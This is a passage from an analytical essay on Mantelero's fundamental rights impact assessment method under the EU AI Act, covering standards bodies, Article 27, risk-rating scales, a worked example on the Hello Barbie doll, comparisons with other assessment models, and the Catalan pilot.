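### Who should write the standards

In practice, many companies will rely on harmonised standards, which the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Mantelero argues that these organisations lack experience with fundamental rights, that business interests dominate their membership, and that their procedures are not transparent and give the public no effective say.

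In a standard for the essay marker, a committee of engineers can specify how to measure the gap between native speakers' marks and other students' marks. If the committee also specifies how large a gap is tolerable, it has decided a question of equal treatment, and a company that follows the standard can presume that it has complied with the law.

Mantelero accepts that a standard could set out a method. It would state which variables an assessor must consider, how to quantify them and how to combine them, and it would have to suit every context in which people use AI. But he would rather give even this task to a public body, and proposes dividing the work into three layers:

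| Layer | Who would set it under Mantelero's proposal | Who sets it under the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for judging risk | The legislator, with the same criteria for every assessment | The legislator, who defines risk by probability and severity but gives detailed criteria only for changes to the list |
| Method for assessing the impact on rights | An EU supervisory body | Mainly standards bodies, for providers |
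| Technical standards for safety and security | Standards bodies | Standards bodies |

For the middle layer, he again takes data protection as a precedent. Supervisory authorities there had both legal expertise and a public mandate, and they played a key part in developing common methods for the DPIA. He suggests that the European AI Office could do the same for AI, with more competence and transparency than a standards body.

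The proposal depends on separating technical questions from questions about rights, but bias testing involves both. The division can work if standards bodies decide how to measure a disparity and the law determines when one is justified. Article 41 of the Act provides a route towards this by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards arrive late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. These would give companies the same presumption of compliance as harmonised standards, and a public institution would be accountable for them.

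The standards have been late, but the Act makes self-assessment depend on them only for biometric systems such as facial recognition. If no harmonised standard exists, the provider of a biometric system must have an outside body assess it. The company that sells the essay marker may assess its own system with or without a standard.

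## Mantelero's alternative: assessing each right in context

Mantelero's alternative to the Act's method starts from the fact that a provider can test its system before sale, but not in every place where customers will use it. One of his examples is an online platform for participatory democracy. The city that buys it chooses the settings, and a poor choice can exclude some residents from the debate. The provider cannot foresee which residents will be excluded, but the 2021 proposal did not require the city to find out.

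The setting can also cause harm when the software works as designed. Mantelero describes an AI system for health screening that functions correctly but relies on poor diagnostic instruments, so patients get more false alarms and missed diagnoses. Better instruments would help these patients more than a better model. Officials under stress in a humanitarian emergency may also enter worse data and misread results they would normally handle well. Article 9 leaves out many of these risks because it covers only those that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

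### From HRESIA to Article 27

In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero (2022) proposed the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA), which takes a system's setting into account. The first part rates the system's effect on each human right. In the second, a committee of experts considers whether the system fits the ethical and social values of the community it will affect. Developers would assess their products. Users would assess their own use of a system, unless they could do little to adapt it.

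The first part adapts the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) that companies use for mines and factories. An HRIA often begins only after a project has drawn criticism, covers a whole region, and leaves the company free to ignore the advice. The HRIA for the Bisha mine in Eritrea took from July 2013 to February 2014. An AI product usually affects fewer rights, so its assessment can be shorter. Mantelero wants it done before anyone uses the product and wants the results to change the design.

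During the drafting of the Act, some argued that Parliament's proposed FRIA was superfluous because the GDPR's article on the DPIA already refers to people's rights and freedoms. Mantelero replies that DPIAs in practice pay little attention to rights other than data protection, and tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms. For example, a university could comply fully with privacy rules when handling its students' essays and still mark some unfairly.

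Parliament's version covered deployers of all Annex III systems except those that run critical infrastructure. Deployers would have had to plan how to reduce each harm, consider the risks to marginalised and vulnerable groups, and notify the national authority. They would also have had to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, who would have had six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized companies could have skipped this consultation.

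The Commission and the Council pressed for a narrower duty. Article 27 keeps the exception for critical infrastructure and now covers only:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services such as education, health care or housing;
- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

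A supermarket chain that uses AI to reject job applicants therefore has no FRIA duty, although the company that sold it the software had to consider the applicants' rights. Mantelero criticises this imbalance.

A covered deployer must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system. It must identify who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they risk and how humans will oversee the system. It must also explain what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints, and update this information when circumstances change. Consultation is now mentioned only in the preamble, which says that deployers "could involve" affected groups. The adopted article no longer expressly requires a mitigation plan or attention to vulnerable groups.

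Mantelero argues that these omissions do not make the duty lighter, because a FRIA without those elements could not protect Charter rights. He also gives "materialisation" an unusual reading, in which a risk materialises when a deployer plans a dangerous use, before any harm occurs, just as the risk of the atomic bomb became real during the experiments to build it. On this reading, Article 27 requires prevention as well as remedies.

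The interpretation is strained because people usually complain after something has gone wrong, although Mantelero notes that they may also object to a plan or to an earlier use. The negotiators also had the option of including an explicit mitigation plan and left it out. His appeal to the Charter is stronger, since a public university must respect its students' rights regardless of what Article 27 requires it to document.

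Enforcement may also be weak. The Act sets no specific fine for neglecting a FRIA and lets member states decide how far to fine public bodies, which are among the main deployers it covers. Mantelero fears that some states will exempt them, and cites Spanish data protection law as a precedent. As a fallback, he suggests that a data protection authority could use Article 35 of the GDPR, which does carry a specific sanction, to demand a DPIA that considers every right at stake. That would work for an essay-marking program, but only because it uses students' personal data.

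### The steps of the assessment

In Mantelero's method, assessors first ask whether the task needs AI at all. He takes the question from the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, in which officials must say whether they considered a process without automation and what would happen if they did not use the system. The assessors ask it again at the end, when they know the risks and can compare them with those of the alternatives. This fills part of the gap he finds in the Act, because the university would have to explain why lecturers should not mark the essays.

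The assessors then describe the system, its data, its purpose, its setting and the safeguards already in place. They identify the people and rights it could affect, using the relevant laws and court decisions in each country. Mantelero wants them to concentrate on harm from problems in the system's design, context or functioning. An automated decision about free health care always affects the right to health, but the assessment should focus on cases such as a patient refused care because of bias. Taken too literally, this would leave out his own example of real-time driver tracking, which harms privacy even when it works perfectly, so a disproportionate purpose has to count as a design problem too.

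For each right, the assessors rate four components as low, medium, high or very high. The definitions come from the 2022 book:

| Component | What the assessors judge | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance of adverse consequences | Improbable | Highly likely |
| Exposure | The share of the relevant group that could be affected | Few or very few | Almost everyone |
| Gravity | The seriousness of the interference with the right | Minor | Serious or even irreversible |
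| Effort | The difficulty of overcoming or reversing the harm | No difficulty | Perhaps impossible |

For each right, assessors combine probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity. They then combine likelihood and severity into an overall rating. Mantelero prefers a four-level scale because assessors are tempted to choose the middle value when there is one.

The 2022 tables used numbers to combine the ratings. By 2024, Mantelero preferred descriptive labels, because nobody can measure discrimination the way a sensor measures temperature. In the book, he also allowed an average across all rights, though he called the result imprecise. In the 2024 article, he rejects a combined index, because good data protection cannot compensate for discrimination by a credit-scoring system. If the risk to even one right is high, he treats the whole system as high-risk.

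The assessors then check whether anything in law justifies the impact, such as a mandatory requirement or a competing right that prevails. They choose measures to reduce the remaining risk, show that they work, and rate each right again. They repeat the process when the technology or its setting changes.

### The connected doll

Mantelero demonstrates the method on Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel had already withdrawn after concerns about its security. A child pressed a button on the doll's belt and spoke, and software in the cloud chose a reply from about 8,000 prepared lines. The software could draw on earlier conversations, and parents could listen to the recordings. In this hypothetical assessment, Mantelero asks what the manufacturer might have found during design.

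Privacy was the right most at risk. The probability of harm was high because children talked to the doll at length, mostly without supervision. Exposure was very high because the default settings put every user at risk. Together these made the likelihood very high. Gravity was high because the users were young and might reveal sensitive information, but the effort needed to remedy the harm was only medium, partly because parents could step in and delete recordings. Severity was therefore medium, and the overall risk was high.

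The risk to freedom of thought came from the values expressed in the doll's prepared lines, such as "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents can look through a children's book before buying it, but few would read 8,000 lines of dialogue. Mantelero still rated the severity low because few lines carried such messages, the messages were not very controversial, and parents could discuss them with their children. He adds that the risk would be much higher if the doll composed its answers from web searches. Toys that use today's language models to generate replies raise a similar problem.

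The third risk was that a hacker might speak to the child through the doll. That was unlikely in a home or school, and the doll could not directly injure anyone, but the hacker could still use it to frighten or manipulate a child.

Mantelero then adds safeguards. The manufacturer would remove questions that invite personal disclosures, leave the speech functions off until a parent activates them, stop routine human review of conversations, and keep the recordings out of marketing. A diverse team would write the lines, and parents could change some of the content. Encryption and stronger authentication would make hacking harder.

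| Right | Likelihood before | Severity before | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Medium | High | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The improvement is modest partly because the real doll already had several of these safeguards. The final likelihood for privacy is low in the book's text and medium in its table, but the overall rating is medium either way.

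The example has the advantage of making the reasoning easier to follow and dispute than a single score would, but it also exposes two problems. Mantelero lowers the gravity of the privacy harm after adding the safeguards, whereas in his 2024 article he accepts only measures that make a harm less likely. He also says the product's history confirms his ranking, because parents worried most about personal data and hacking. This is weak confirmation, since he knew about those worries when he made the ratings.

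Two medium risks remain at the end, and the method has no clear rule for whether the manufacturer may sell the doll. Mantelero says further rounds depend on the level of residual risk and "its acceptability", the word he criticises in the Act. His standard is stricter than the Act's because only a prevailing right or legally protected interest can justify a high risk, but he gives no equally clear test for a medium one.

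### Rival scales

Mantelero made many of his choices in response to flaws he saw in assessment models that several public institutions had already produced. Britain's Alan Turing Institute drafted one of these models, HUDERIA, for the Council of Europe. It assesses effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sorts the number of people affected into four fixed bands, the lowest of which runs from 1 to 10,000.

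Mantelero imagines a national health service whose AI system discriminates against people with a rare disease. If only 5,000 people have the disease, the case falls in HUDERIA's lowest band, even though the system could harm all of them. On his own scale, exposure is very high because he measures the share of the group that is at risk.

His scale suits rights better, since a patient's right is no weaker when few others share the illness. But the result depends on how the assessors define the group, and if they count all patients, exposure is low again. The scale also gives the same rating to a system that could harm all 5,000 members of one group and one that could harm all five million members of another. An authority deciding which system to inspect first would want to know how many people each could harm as well.

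Mantelero also criticizes HUDERIA for giving up to six points for severity and up to four for likelihood with little explanation of the weighting. He objects, too, that it pairs each level of gravity with a fixed duration. It treats catastrophic harms as always irreversible and serious ones as always temporary, although in practice a serious harm can also be irreversible.

The Canadian model produces a single score from a questionnaire. By Mantelero's count, effects on fundamental rights account for at most 20 of its 126 points for raw impact, while data management accounts for 44. An agency that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its impact score, and he finds no evidence for either figure. An agency could therefore improve its result through good project management without removing the harm to a particular right. He still values the model's questions about alternatives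 and its list of possible safeguards.

The Dutch interior ministry's model, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, takes officials through why they want an algorithm, what it will be and how they will use it. Mantelero finds its questions and scenarios useful in the early stages. But the model grades how serious an interference with a right would be without properly considering how likely it is. It also lets officials weigh rights against effectiveness and other public values, which he thinks puts rights on the same level as ordinary policy goals.

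### Expert judgement and cost

Mantelero's own ratings also depend on judgement. His tables don't determine whether a child's loss of privacy is "significant" or "serious", so experts have to decide with the help of case law. He recommends four levels on each side of the matrix but wants experts to adapt it to each case. This flexibility weakens his complaint that the Act has no common measure, because a provider and a university could both follow his method and still reach different results by combining the same ratings differently.

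A full assessment also costs money, though Mantelero expects the cost to fall as experts gain experience. That is plausible for a bank with dozens of systems. But a small town that buys one program to screen benefit claims may have no human rights lawyer, and it will learn little from a single assessment.

In the chapter he finished in 2023, Mantelero rejects 300-page models and warns that unrealistic standards and cumbersome procedures could turn the FRIA into a box-ticking exercise. He accepts that the AI Office's questionnaire template, which may include an automated tool, could help deployers describe a system and its setting, but it cannot determine how far a safeguard reduces a particular risk. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, also calls the temptation to use a simple checklist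 dangerous.

Assessing AI systems one at a time can miss their combined effect. Mantelero discusses a plan for Toronto's waterfront by Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The plan would have used data to manage transport, buildings and social services. Each service might look tolerable alone, even though one company could see residents' lives across all of them. Mantelero recommends an additional assessment of the whole project, but does not work through the ratings because that would take extensive local research.

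### Who speaks for the people affected

Mantelero calls participation the underdeveloped part of the FRIA. He wanted more than the six weeks Parliament proposed, which he considered closer to consultation than to real participation. The final text requires even less, and it doesn't specify how to identify the affected groups or who may represent them. A student union can speak for students whose essays are marked by a program, but people whom a bank's algorithm places in the same risk category may not know that the category exists, let alone have a representative.

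Mantelero's doll example shows how hard it is to do an assessment without the people affected, because he had to infer what parents would have said from their documented reactions to the real product. Even when affected people take part, his method uses their knowledge mainly to inform the ratings, which experts decide.

In a policy brief, the Spanish consumer organisation CECU (2025) calls for affected people to have real influence from the outset, for deployers to publish the results, and for assessments to be able to stop a deployment. Publication, which Article 27 does not require, would help most where affected people have no representative, because a rejected borrower could learn what the bank had considered.

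### The method in use

Organisations have begun to test the method voluntarily, before any deployer has to complete a FRIA. The Catalan Data Protection Authority presented a FRIA model to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025 and describes it as the first in Europe applied to specific cases. According to DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a page from the Polytechnic University of Turin, Mantelero led the project. He worked with a group of data protection officers convened by the authority.

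The Croatian edition, *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), lists authors from two Catalan universities, CaixaBank and the council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat, a town near Barcelona. The council's involvement suggests that smaller institutions can use the method too, although this council had help from Mantelero's project and most others will not have that help.

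The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) says that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have since adopted the model. It also reports that the cases showed the need for internal experts and for teams that combine knowledge of AI, fundamental rights and risk management. An award entry presents a project in its best light, and adoption is evidence that institutions find the method useful, not that it prevents harm. But adoption answers the objection that assessing each right is too complicated to attempt, especially since the providers and deployers in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' study had no structured method.

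In Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, the authority's president, Meritxell Borràs, said that if an assessment finds a significant risk, someone must find a way to "eliminate or minimize it". For a university deciding whether to use an essay-marking program, the hard cases will be those in which it can only minimise the risk.
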